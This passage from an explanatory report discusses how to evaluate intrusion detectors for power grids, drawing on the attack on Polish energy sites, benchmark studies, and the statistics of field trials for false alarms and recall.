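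Tests that confine the attacker to one substation may also be unrealistic. The attackers in Poland reached at least 30 sites, and CERT Polska notes that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords across facilities. In two cases, the attackers also disabled protection relays, so a threat model should allow for protection failing.

One attack doesn't show that concealment is unrealistic. These attackers wanted immediate damage, whereas Stuxnet's operators needed to stay hidden while the damage accumulated. Public reports also underrepresent well-hidden attacks, because victims are less likely to discover them. The attackers' identity is disputed, but it is less useful to a tester than the access they obtained. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska linked the attackers to a group associated with Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET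 and Dragos attributed the attack to a different group with moderate confidence.

### Cheap tests and field trials

Benchmarks can still expose serious flaws quickly and without risk to the power supply. Ozbek and colleagues dropped a twelfth detector, SOD, from their comparison after one clean run, with about 34 minutes of training, showed that it tended to rate attacks as more normal than normal operation. Its F1 was 0.20, slightly worse than the 0.22 it would have scored by flagging everything. Kus and colleagues also used a benchmark to show that their classifiers could not recognise new attacks. They published their code, so other researchers can run the same test on other detectors.

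A failure on a benchmark is usually more informative than a success. A detector that misses frozen readings in a clean recording is unlikely to find them reliably among the gaps and noise in data from a working grid. A success shows only that the detector worked against certain attacks on certain data. This limitation is part of the Department of Energy's case for using Stormbreaker rather than relying only on fixed tests.

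A field trial could measure false alarms under real conditions. Kus and colleagues list tuning, sampling rates and changes in plant operation among the obstacles to practical use, all of which are hard to assess from a short recording. Urbina and colleagues came closer to real conditions by using traffic recorded at a working water utility. As of July 2026, Sandia's C2E2 had not yet undergone its utility trial.

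A utility could test the detector by running it on live data and logging its alarms without acting on them. If false alarms occur independently at a constant rate, a trial of T days without a false alarm gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/T per day. Showing that a detector raises fewer than one false alarm every 30 days would take about 90 days without one. A trial from June to August would still not measure the false alarm rate in winter.

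Measuring recall is harder, because a real attack may never occur during the trial. The utility could insert simulated attacks into a copy of the live data and run the detector on that copy. If the detector caught all 20 of 20 independent attacks, the utility could be 95% confident that it would catch at least 86% of attacks of the same kind. Measuring evasion would require some attacks designed to evade that particular detector. The utility would still need an emulator or an isolated test grid to see how the grid and its operators respond to a false reading.
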